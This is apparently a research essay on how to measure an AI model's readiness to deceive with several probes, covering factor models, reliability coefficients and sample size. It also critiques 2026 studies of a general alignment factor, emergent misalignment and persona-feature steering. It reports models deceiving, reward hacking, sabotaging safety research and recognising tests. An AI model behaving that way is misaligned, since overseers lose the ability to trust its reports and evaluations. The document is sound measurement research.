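Before using the formula, a researcher with at least three judges can check one of its main assumptions, that all the judges respond equally to quality and to the shared error. If they do, every pair of judges has the same covariance. Sunkavalli measures how much the covariances differ and compares the result with a threshold that sampling error would exceed only 5% of the time. Three human raters who scored 431 stories failed the test, with a value of 0.589 against a threshold of 0.247. Six language models from six providers, which judged 499 answers to mathematics and science questions, also failed, with a value of 0.175 against a threshold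 of 0.064. The models' loadings on quality ranged from 0.324 to 0.870.

For the language models, Sunkavalli constructed three references whose errors had known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the judges' shared error. The formula estimated these correlations as 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Dividing each judge's ratings by its true loading on quality improved the estimates to 0.024, 0.268 and 0.558, but finding those loadings required the correct answers. A standard factor model that estimates the loadings was weakly identified on this panel and did not recover the correlations either. No real panel has yet passed the test, so the formula's accuracy outside simulations is unknown.

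## How precisely the probes place one model

A team that has identified every loading still doesn't know how deceptive any particular variant is. The loadings describe how scores and the trait vary together across all 200 variants, but the decision to release a variant depends on its own trait level, which the team has to estimate from a few scores that all contain error. Given enough variants, three probes with independent errors and loadings of 0.3 would identify the trait, but their average would share only 23% of its variance with the trait.

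### Averaging probes that share a method

Suppose k probes come from one family. Each standardised score owes 36% of its variance to the trait, 16% to a method factor that all k probes share, and 48% to noise of its own. Averaging leaves the trait and the method effect as they are, because every probe contains both, and divides the variance of the noise by k. The squared correlation between the average and the trait is therefore

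0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.48/k).

This is 0.53 for three probes and 0.63 for ten. As k grows, it approaches 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, which is the upper limit for probes from this family.

Researchers usually report a reliability coefficient instead, such as Cronbach's alpha. If all the probes correlate with one another at r, alpha equals

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In this example r is 0.52, the sum of the trait's share and the method's share, so alpha includes the method factor as if it were part of the trait. The same happens with response bias in a questionnaire. With r as the reliability of a single probe, the same expression is the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer. Setting r to 0.36 gives the reliability the average would have if all the errors were independent.

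| Probes | Squared correlation with the trait | Cronbach's alpha | Spearman–Brown, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling of 0.69 is the same value that four probes with independent errors would reach. The effective number of votes levelled off in a similar way for panels of judges.

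*Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH* (Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues, 2005) cites a result by Roderick McDonald that connects a test's reliability to the whole domain of similar items from which the test draws its own. In this example, an alpha of 0.92 means that the average of the ten probes has a squared correlation of 0.92 with the average of all possible probes of the same design. That second average contains the method factor as well as the disposition, so 0.92 is not the squared correlation with the disposition alone.

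The difference matters when estimating the trait level of a single variant. If everything is normally distributed, the 95% margin around the estimate is ±1.96√(1 − R²) standard deviations, where R² is the squared correlation between the estimate and the trait. Using 0.92 for R² gives a margin of ±0.57 standard deviations, but the correct margin is ±1.19.

For tests with several groups of items, Zinbarg and colleagues recommend a coefficient called omega-hierarchical, which counts only the general factor:

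ω_h = (sum of the loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the summed scores.

In one of their examples, they set three items to load on the general factor at 0.4 and three at 0.5, and each set of three to load at 0.6 on its own group factor. Alpha is 0.76, but the general factor accounts for only 45% of the variance of the total score. A researcher who had only the covariances of the six items could not recover the 45%, because three probes in each of two families do not determine the loadings on the general factor. Any value from 44% to 59% would fit those covariances.

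Omega-hierarchical also gives the wrong answer if all the probes belong to one family. Its group factors each affect only some of the probes, so it can't distinguish a method factor that affects all of them from the general factor. For the ten probes above, omega-hierarchical would be 0.92, the same as alpha.

Psychometricians disagree about whether shared error should count towards reliability. Zinbarg and colleagues include group factors in the true score, which makes alpha a lower bound on reliability. Others they cite, including Tenko Raykov, treat the covariance from those factors as error and conclude that alpha can be too high. The second convention is safer for a team that wants to know about deception.

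Spreading the probes over several families raises the limit on the squared correlation. With one probe from each of three families whose errors are unrelated, the squared correlation is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.64/3), or 0.63, which is as good as ten probes from one family. Using three probes from each of the three families raises it to 0.77.

### Two sets of trait values that fit equally well

An average gives every probe the same weight, and a team that knows the loadings can do better. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to λ/(1 − λ²), so a probe counts for more if it has a high loading and little error. The squared correlation between the best weighted score and the trait is

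R² = S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the probes.

For the first three probes of the running example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, S is 1.78 + 0.96 + 0.56 = 3.30, and R² is 0.77. A plain average gives an R² of 0.74, so the weights make little difference. Adding the questionnaire raises R² only to 0.78.

*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) gives 50% as the minimum variance a score should share with the factor, and 80% or 90% as more reasonable benchmarks. Three equally good probes would need loadings of 0.76 to reach 80% and 0.87 to reach 90%. With loadings of 0.6 and independent errors, it would take 16 probes to reach 90%.

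An R² of 0.77 leaves a margin of 0.95 standard deviations on either side of each estimate. If the best score puts a variant one standard deviation above average, its trait level could be from about 0.05 to 1.95. If two variants' estimates differ by half a standard deviation, there is about a 77% chance that the higher-scoring one is really more deceptive.

The remaining uncertainty has an odd consequence, which statisticians call factor-score indeterminacy. Write T̂ for the best score, which has a variance of 0.77. Now take any variable s that is unrelated to all three probe scores and has a variance of 0.23, such as a suitably scaled list of random numbers, and form two sets of trait values:

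T′ = T̂ + s and T″ = T̂ − s.

Both sets have a variance of 1, correlate with the probes at exactly 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and leave errors that are uncorrelated with one another. Either set could be the trait, because both meet every requirement of the factor model. Yet a variant with T̂ = 0.4 and s = 0.6 scores 1.0 in the first set, which is clearly above average, and −0.2 in the second, which is slightly below average.

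Louis Guttman showed that the lowest possible correlation between two such sets is 2R² − 1, which is 0.535 here. Peeters (2026) points out in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that two admissible sets can be uncorrelated when R² is 0.5. A single probe with a loading of 0.7 has an R² of 0.49, slightly below that level.

Edwin Wilson noticed the problem when he reviewed Spearman's 1927 book on intelligence. Grice (2001), in *Computing and evaluating factor scores*, wrote that most researchers were still unaware of it, and Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, found that few textbooks on multivariate statistics mention it.

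Researchers disagree about how much indeterminacy matters. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it only means the scores give a probability distribution for the trait instead of a single value, so researchers should report that uncertainty. Peeters agrees that they should, but doesn't think this solves the problem. The best score still has less variance than the trait, and infinitely many other sets of trait values remain possible.

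For a decision about one variant, Bartholomew's view seems sufficient, because the margin of 0.95 already reflects the team's uncertainty. Peeters's objection matters more when the team wants to relate the trait to something else. Suppose the number of lies each variant tells in ordinary use is unrelated to all three probe scores. That number could still correlate with the trait at 0.48 in one admissible set and at −0.48 in another, and the team can't tell from the loadings which is right.

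Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears only as the number of probes grows without limit. The proof requires each new probe to keep adding information after accounting for the errors it shares with the others. Probes from one family with a common method factor don't meet this condition, so their average levels off at 0.69.

The psych package for the statistical language R, which the Personality Project documents, can report R², the squared correlation between factor scores and the factor. But the fitted model defines that factor, which may not be deception alone. For ten probes from one family, a one-factor model would give an R² of 0.92, and a team could easily mistake this for how precisely it had measured deception.

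### How many units

The calculations so far assume that the team knows the loadings exactly, but it has to estimate them from a limited number of units. With 24 models, the sample size in *Pressure Reveals Character*, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.75. The three-probe formula, σ₁₂σ₁₃/σ₂₃, combines three such correlations, whose sampling errors partly cancel because they come from the same units. Allowing for this, the standard error of the first loading in the running example is about 0.82/√n, where n is the number of units, by a standard large-sample approximation for normally distributed scores. The table gives approximate 95% intervals.

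| Units | For a correlation of 0.5 | For a loading of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.12 to 0.75 | 0.53 to 1.21 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| 2,500 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

The approximation is crude for 24 models, but it suggests that about one sample in seven would give an impossible loading above 1, even though the one-factor model is correct and all three probes are good. With 200 variants, the trait's share of the first probe's variance could still be from 48% to 85%. Narrowing the loading's interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,000 variants.

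This uncertainty also affects the individual estimates. Small errors in the weights have little effect, but the margin around each variant's trait level depends on the loadings. With the other two loadings unchanged, the margin would rise from 0.95 to 1.06 if the first loading were 0.69, and fall to 0.69 if it were 0.92.

Rules of thumb for the number of units vary widely. *Sample size in factor analysis*, a study of such rules, quotes Richard Gorsuch's recommendation of at least 100. Jackson, Voth and Frey (2013) note that the number needed also depends on the size of the loadings and the number of probes per factor, so no single number can suit every design.

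These figures treat every model as an independent draw, but released models are not independent. Models from one lineage share training data and methods, and are often built from the same earlier version, so their scores tend to be similar. Suppose 24 models come from six unrelated lineages of four, and on each probe the scores of two models in the same lineage correlate at 0.5. If the probes also correlate as strongly between lineages as within them, the sample gives as much information as about 24/(1 + 3 × 0.5²), or 14, independent models. The interval around a correlation of 0.5 between two probes then runs from about −0.05 to 0.82, so it no longer excludes zero. If the models in each lineage were exact copies, the sample would be equivalent to only six independent models.

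Fine-tuned variants are closer to independent if the team draws each variant's training mixture separately. Successive checkpoints of one training run are the least independent, because each differs only slightly from the one before.

### A few good probes or many

Researchers who use factor models give conflicting advice about how many probes to use. In *Is More Ever Too Much*, Marsh and colleagues (1998) simulated different numbers of indicators (the usual word for probes in this literature) and different sample sizes. Later researchers cite this study for a compensatory effect, in which more indicators per factor make up for a smaller sample.

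The running example shows why this should happen. If the team could observe the trait directly, the standard error of the first loading would be (1 − 0.8²)/√n, or 0.36/√n, which is less than half the standard error with three probes. Adding probes with independent errors moves the standard error towards that limit. With 24 models, it would fall from 0.17 to 0.07 at best. Achieving the same reduction with only three probes would take more than 100 additional models.

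By contrast, Hayduk and Littvay (2012) argue in *Should researchers use single indicators, best indicators, or multiple indicators* that one or two indicators are often enough and more than three are rarely worthwhile. They think an additional measurement is more useful for representing another variable, such as a possible confounder, than for measuring the same variable again.

Hayduk and Littvay's main argument is that the factor may not be the variable a team wants to measure. Suppose an intention to deceive leads to deceptive acts, but other things, such as skill at lying, also affect the acts. An activation probe responds to the intention and a scenario test to the acts. In a one-factor model of the two scores, the factor can only be the intention, because that is their common cause, and skill at lying is treated as error. A team that cares about the acts would then be estimating the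 wrong variable. More probes of intention would fit the model well but make the mistake harder to undo, and Hayduk and Littvay describe such a factor as "entrenched".

They also give an example in which repeating one measurement did not produce a common factor. Hayduk had used the same procedure ten times on the same participants to measure how close they would let an experimenter come before feeling uncomfortable. A one-factor model clearly did not fit. The model that eventually fitted gave each measurement its own latent variable, with each variable influencing the next.

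With a single probe, the data can't separate the probe's error from the trait. Hayduk and Littvay ask researchers to fix the error variance in advance from what they know about the measurement, then halve and double it to see how much the results change. For the distance measurements, they assumed 3% error. Nobody could justify such a precise figure for an activation probe. Even if the team correctly guessed an error variance of 0.36 for its first probe, halving and doubling it would give a range of 28% to 82% for the trait's share, which is wider than the interval from three probes with 200 variants.

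Their suggestion for shared method effects is more useful here. They recommend measuring the method with an indicator that uses the same procedure but is unrelated to the trait. For a judged scenario test, this could be the same judge's ratings of answers to harmless questions where no variant has a reason to lie. If the judge penalises terse answers, the penalty should appear in these ratings too, and the team can include it as a separate variable.

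The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the case for many indicators assumes that the factor model is correct, which Hayduk and Littvay doubt. For probes of language models, the source of the additional probes matters more than their number. One probe with a loading of 0.8 has a squared correlation of 0.64 with the trait, slightly higher than that of the average score on ten probes from one family with loadings of 0.6. Once a family has two or three good probes, a team will usually gain more by adding a new family than by adding another probe from the same one.

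## Whether a shared factor is a disposition

Even if a team has identified a factor, estimated its loadings precisely and scored every variant on it, the factor may not be readiness to deceive. Factor analysis shows that a single variable could account for the correlations, but quite different causes can produce the same correlations, including some that lie with the judge or the developers rather than the models. Two studies from 2026 looked for a common factor behind many alignment tests, with widely different results.

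### Two searches for a common factor

*Pressure Reveals Character*, by Nora Petrova and John Burden, scores models from nine developers on behaviours such as sycophancy, privacy protection and strategic deception. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Akshay Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, collects the scores of the company's models on existing alignment evaluations.

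| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 24, from nine developers | 13, all from OpenAI |
| Tests | 37 behaviours | 33 evaluations |
| Mean correlation between tests | .540 | .107 (rank correlation) |
| Variance on the first principal component | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| First component in random data | up to 14.4% (95th percentile) | 15.3–20.8% (95% range) |

Both results exceed chance. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, much like general intelligence in people, while Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that the evaluations share some structure.

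One possible reason for the gap is that a single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated every conversation in Petrova and Burden's study on the same five-point scale. If its ratings are biased towards a model's style, that model may score higher on all 37 behaviours, which would create a method factor. OpenAI's evaluations, by contrast, come from many groups and use different formats and graders. The scenarios are less likely to have introduced a single shared error, because Petrova and Burden took some from two automated tools, Bloom and Petri, and wrote the others themselves.

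Petrova and Burden checked their judge. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of 50 conversations, and at 0.77 and 0.72 with those of judges from OpenAI and Google on about 450. They found almost no bias towards Claude models. But the judge, the human raters and the other judges may all favour the same style. The judge and the human raters also rarely picked the same faults in a response, even when their scores agreed (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). An overall impression may therefore have influenced the ratings more than the particular behaviour did.

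The range of models probably matters too. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the overall scores that Petrova and Burden publish, compared with about 35% expected by chance for nine developers. The variance among models from one developer is on average about a quarter of the total. If the variance of the common factor fell to a quarter and the errors stayed the same, the mean correlation would fall from .54 to about .22. Sampling models from only one company could therefore explain much of the gap, although OpenAI's four models in this study differed more than most developers' models did.

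Capability is a weaker explanation for the difference between the two studies' mean correlations. Petrova and Burden found that the common factor correlated at .72 with an index of general capability. They had the index for only 19 models, so the 95% interval runs from about .39 to .88, and capability could account for anything from 16% to 78% of the factor's variance. If capability affects the tests only through the common factor, removing capability would lower their mean correlation from .54 to about .36. When Jagadeesh and colleagues removed a capability score based on three benchmarks, their mean correlation fell from .107 to .063, so a large difference between the studies would remain.

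Finally, the 37 behaviours overlap. They include deception, strategic deception, deception resistance, honesty and lying by omission, which would correlate even if alignment had no general factor. OpenAI's suite has overlapping tests as well, but two of its reward-hacking benchmarks, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly with each other. (Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task.)

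Neither study can show which of these explanations is right. Running Petrova and Burden's scenarios on the 13 OpenAI models would help, because if the mean correlation stayed near .5, the range of models could not be the main cause.

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they have fewer models than behaviours and that the factor structure may be unstable. Self-preservation, the one exception to their general factor, had a loading of −.113, which they interpret as a possible conflict with general alignment. With 24 models, the interval around that value runs from about −.49 to .30, so the loading could easily be zero or positive. They also misread the sign. A high score on this behaviour means a model accepts shutdown, so a negative loading would mean better-behaved models accept it slightly less, whereas Petrova and Burden describe these models as less self-preserving.

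### What alpha and principal components can show

Petrova and Burden report a Cronbach's alpha of .978 as a sign that the 37 behaviours reliably measure a common construct. But alpha adds nothing to the mean correlation except the number of tests. For standardised scores it is

37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.9775.

The same formula gives an alpha of about 0.80 for OpenAI's 33 evaluations, whose mean correlation is only .107. Psychologists often accept that value for a questionnaire, so a long enough list of tests can look like a good scale even when the tests have little in common.

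The first principal component has a similar weakness. It is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across models, so it can include test-specific error and the effect of a shared judge as well as the trait. If k tests all correlate at r, the component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which is 55% for 37 tests at .54. That figure is the same whether the trait contributes all of the .54, or the trait contributes .30 and a shared judge contributes .24. A factor model would leave out the test-specific error but not the judge's contribution.

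A first component explains some of the variance even in random data. To measure how much, Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models, which destroys any real relation between evaluations. The first component still explained 15.3–20.8% of the variance, so the 28.2% they found in the unshuffled scores is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also fitted the component to all but one evaluation and used it to predict the one left out. The predictions had a mean rank correlation of .288 with the actual scores, and .165 after they removed capability. Chance would give values between about −.10 and .10. This is better evidence of common structure than alpha, because the left-out evaluation had no part in building the component. However, an error shared by all the evaluations would improve the predictions just as a trait would.

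### The same correlations without a single trait

A perfect one-factor pattern can arise without a single underlying trait, even when there are no method effects. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916, in reply to Spearman. He supposed that each mental test draws on a random sample from a pool of many small, independent causes, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

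For language models, the small causes could be thousands of separate habits, such as inventing a reference when none comes to mind. Let probe i respond to a random share pᵢ of N habits that each have a variance of 1. Its variance is pᵢN. Two probes have about pᵢpⱼN habits in common, which is their covariance, so their correlation is

pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ).

This is a one-factor pattern with loadings of √pᵢ. If the four probes in the running example respond to 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the habits, the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and every tetrad equation holds. The factor then represents the total of all the habits. A team could still use it to rank variants, but the factor would have no single cause that the team could find and remove.

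Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another alternative in 2006, in which abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. Something similar might happen when a model trains. For example, a model that hides its mistakes could take more shortcuts without being penalized, and would then have more to hide.

Suppose the level of each of four behaviours equals its own independent starting tendency plus a fifth of the sum of the other three levels. If the starting tendencies have equal variances, all six correlations are 0.67. One factor with loadings of 0.82 fits them perfectly, although nothing in the model corresponds to it.

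Reinforcement of this kind takes time, so comparing checkpoints from training might reveal it. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models began trying to sabotage safety research at about the same point in training as they learned to exploit their rewards. A common cause would explain simultaneous changes better than gradual reinforcement would, but a researcher would need closely spaced checkpoints to be sure the changes were simultaneous.

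Petrova and Burden themselves raise a third possibility, that developers train many behaviours at once, so a company that works hard on honesty also works hard on privacy. The behaviours would then correlate across companies even if they were entirely separate within each model. The large differences between developers make this explanation hard to dismiss. If it is correct, the factor would not predict the behaviour of a model trained only for honesty.

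The team in the running example can avoid this problem because it controls the training data. If mixtures with many lies also contain a lot of flattery, lying and flattery will correlate across the variants for that reason. The team could remove this source of correlation by choosing the amount of each ingredient independently at random.

### Proportional shifts

Changing the trait gives a stronger test than observing how scores vary. Under the one-factor equation, if training changes the trait by d and leaves the errors unchanged, the average score on probe i shifts by λᵢd, so dividing each probe's shift by its loading must give d for every probe. If extra honesty training lowers readiness to deceive by 0.5, the four probes in the running example should shift by −0.40, −0.35, −0.30 and −0.25. If the training only taught the variants to describe themselves as honest, the questionnaire score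 would shift and the other probe scores would not.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, turn this into a formal test. They distinguish a basic factor model, which only describes the correlations, from a structural one, in which everything that affects the scores or follows from them does so through the factor. If the structural model holds, then for any outside variable Z,

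λᵢ × (difference in average xⱼ) = λⱼ × (difference in average xᵢ),

where the differences are between units with two different values of Z. The outside variable can be a treatment, a later outcome or anything else that is unrelated to the scores once the factor is held fixed. The earlier calculation that used the share of lying examples in place of a third probe relied on this condition, and with enough probes a team can test it.

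VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire with a high alpha and apparently one factor. They used data on 12,135 people, with death within four years as the outside variable. An earlier analysis had found that agreement with four of the items was associated with a lower risk of death, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. For the fifth item, which says that the person would change almost nothing if they could live their life over, the ratio was 0.98, or practically no relation. The test rejected the structural model (P = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹), so a single satisfaction variable could explain how the answers correlated with one another but not how they related to death.

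This version of the test needs correct loadings. If the two activation probes share an error covariance of 0.15, the three-probe formula estimates loadings of 0.90, 0.79 and 0.53. Dividing the shifts of −0.40, −0.35 and −0.30 by these gives −0.44, −0.44 and −0.56. Because these values differ, the test would wrongly reject a trait that drives all three probes. A team that is sure its training changed only the trait could instead use the mismatch to detect the shared error.

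VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore also give a version of the test that needs no loadings. It requires only two probes, but at least three values of Z, such as no honesty training, a little and a lot. If the structural model holds, each probe's shift is the product of one number for the probe and one for the amount of training. For example, if a little training shifts the first activation probe by −0.40 and the questionnaire by −0.25, and a lot shifts the activation probe by −0.80, then a lot must shift the questionnaire by −0.50. This version also rejected the structural model for the life satisfaction scale.

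A rejection may mean that the intervention affected some probes directly or that there are several traits, but the test doesn't identify which model is correct. Passing the test is not proof, though VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would count passes across many different treatments and outcomes as evidence.

Training can shift probes in proportion to their loadings even without a single underlying trait. If a method factor affects every probe in proportion to the probe's loading, training that changes only the method factor produces this pattern. Teaching model variants to recognise tests could do this. The pattern also occurs under Thomson's model, in which each probe draws on a number of habits, if training weakens all the habits equally, because probes that draw on more habits shift more. Narrow interventions are therefore more informative than broad ones.

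The test also needs precise data. If the team gives the extra training to 100 variants and compares them with the other 100, each standardised shift has a standard error of about 0.14, which is too large to reliably distinguish a shift of −0.40 from one of −0.25. Scoring the same variants before and after training would be more precise, because lasting differences between variants cancel out.

### Training on health conversations

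Jagadeesh and colleagues ran an intervention close to this design. They continued training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. In one version, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations about health and rewarded beneficial behaviour such as admitting uncertainty. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the gains were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on one evaluation. A related experiment suggests that the behaviour rewarded matters more than the topic of the conversations. When the researchers used conversations from many domains but rewarded only general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared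 with seven when they rewarded beneficial behaviour.

Gains on nearly all evaluations are what one trait with positive loadings would produce. But Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test proportionality. They do not compare the gains with the loadings from their analysis of 13 models, and they name the evaluations with high loadings without giving the values. They do give detailed results for four evaluations, where a higher score is better:

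| Evaluation | Comparison model | Health-trained model | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 3.7 | 23% |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 4.3 | 72% |
| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 26.4 | 31% |
| Deception in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 | 6.8 | 17% |

Measured in points, reward hacking improved about seven times as much as general misalignment, whose gain was not significant. Measured as a share of the room for improvement, the difference is small, and the alignment questions improved most. A linear factor model cannot hold near the top of a scale, where scores have little room to rise. OpenAI has the data to test whether the gains are proportional to the loadings, which would require dividing each gain by the evaluation's standard deviation across models and then by its loading.

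The training may also have changed something other than a disposition to behave well. Jagadeesh and colleagues examined this in a model they had trained on beneficial behaviour in many domains. It refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, while the comparison model refused 13.2%. On the prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so they concluded that refusals could not explain the improvement.

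On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.15 to 0.23 on the seven of 20 evaluations that measure traits the training had rewarded, but by only 0.06 on average on the other 13. Three of the four evaluations closest to deception barely changed: deception in the chain of thought by −0.003, scheming by +0.002, and deception about images and other media by +0.011. The fourth, deceptive tool use, improved by 0.072. This comparison leaves out prompts that either model refused, so much of any improvement on the first three may come from refusing more often. The omitted prompts may be the ones where the models' behaviour differed most, and refusing is sometimes the right response. Still, a general willingness to refuse is a different disposition from honesty.

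Another possible explanation is that the model recognised when it was being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations for the same model used real or user-reported conversations, which look less like tests. The model improved on 14 of these, but by 3.6 points on average, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. So the improvement was not confined to artificial prompts, although recognising tests may have added to it. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out this explanation.

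A disposition should also last when the situation changes. The researchers told both models to act as a bad medical adviser and scored them on five health and mental-health evaluations. The comparison model's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the other model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The other model's trained behaviour was therefore harder to override with a prompt, at least on topics close to some of what it was trained on.

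### Similar rates and different profiles

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviours before and after, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. To separate emergent misalignment from what the models had learned directly, they removed test questions from the same domain as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers.

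If one trait caused all the changes in a model, each shift would be the product of one number for the behaviour and one for the dataset, as in VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's second version. Two fine-tuned copies of that model with the same overall rate of misalignment should then have nearly the same profile across the eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues found fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate but very different profiles.

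This suggests that models can go wrong in more than one way. The evidence against a single trait is not conclusive, because the comparison includes different models, not just versions of one. Some of the differences may also be noise, since the researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once. They did divide each shift by the room available for change, which reduces the problem with OpenAI's raw gains. A formal test of proportional shifts on these data would be a natural next step.

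### Directions that change many behaviours

Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations without training it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o trained on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations as it wrote.

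Ten features affected misalignment most. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also separated all the aligned models in the study from all the misaligned ones.

Similar results exist for other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models. Steering made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it brought misaligned models' rates of such answers nearly back to their original levels.

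Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the relevant activation directions before any harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

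These experiments show that some internal variables can change many misaligned behaviours at once, which would be unexpected if the behaviours came from independent habits, as in Thomson's account. They do not show that there is only one such variable. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different data had different profiles of misaligned behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of them. Nadaf removed several directions together, which also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. The intervention may therefore have blocked much of the learning and not just a disposition.

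The effect may also be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. After equalising the lengths, the researchers found that models could again move back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

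Even if steering a model along one direction reliably changes many behaviours, that direction need not explain why models differ in them. Alcohol makes people louder, clumsier and more careless at once, but sober people differ in these ways for other reasons. Steering also produces a temporary state rather than a lasting disposition.

For a more direct test, the team could measure how active the direction is in each of the 200 variants, averaged over many situations, and control for it statistically. If the direction carries the trait and the team measures it accurately, the correlations among the scenario test, the questionnaire and other separate probes should almost disappear. The clean separation that Wang and colleagues found between aligned and misaligned models is weaker evidence, because the two groups had trained on different data, and any lasting trace of that data could also have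 separated them.
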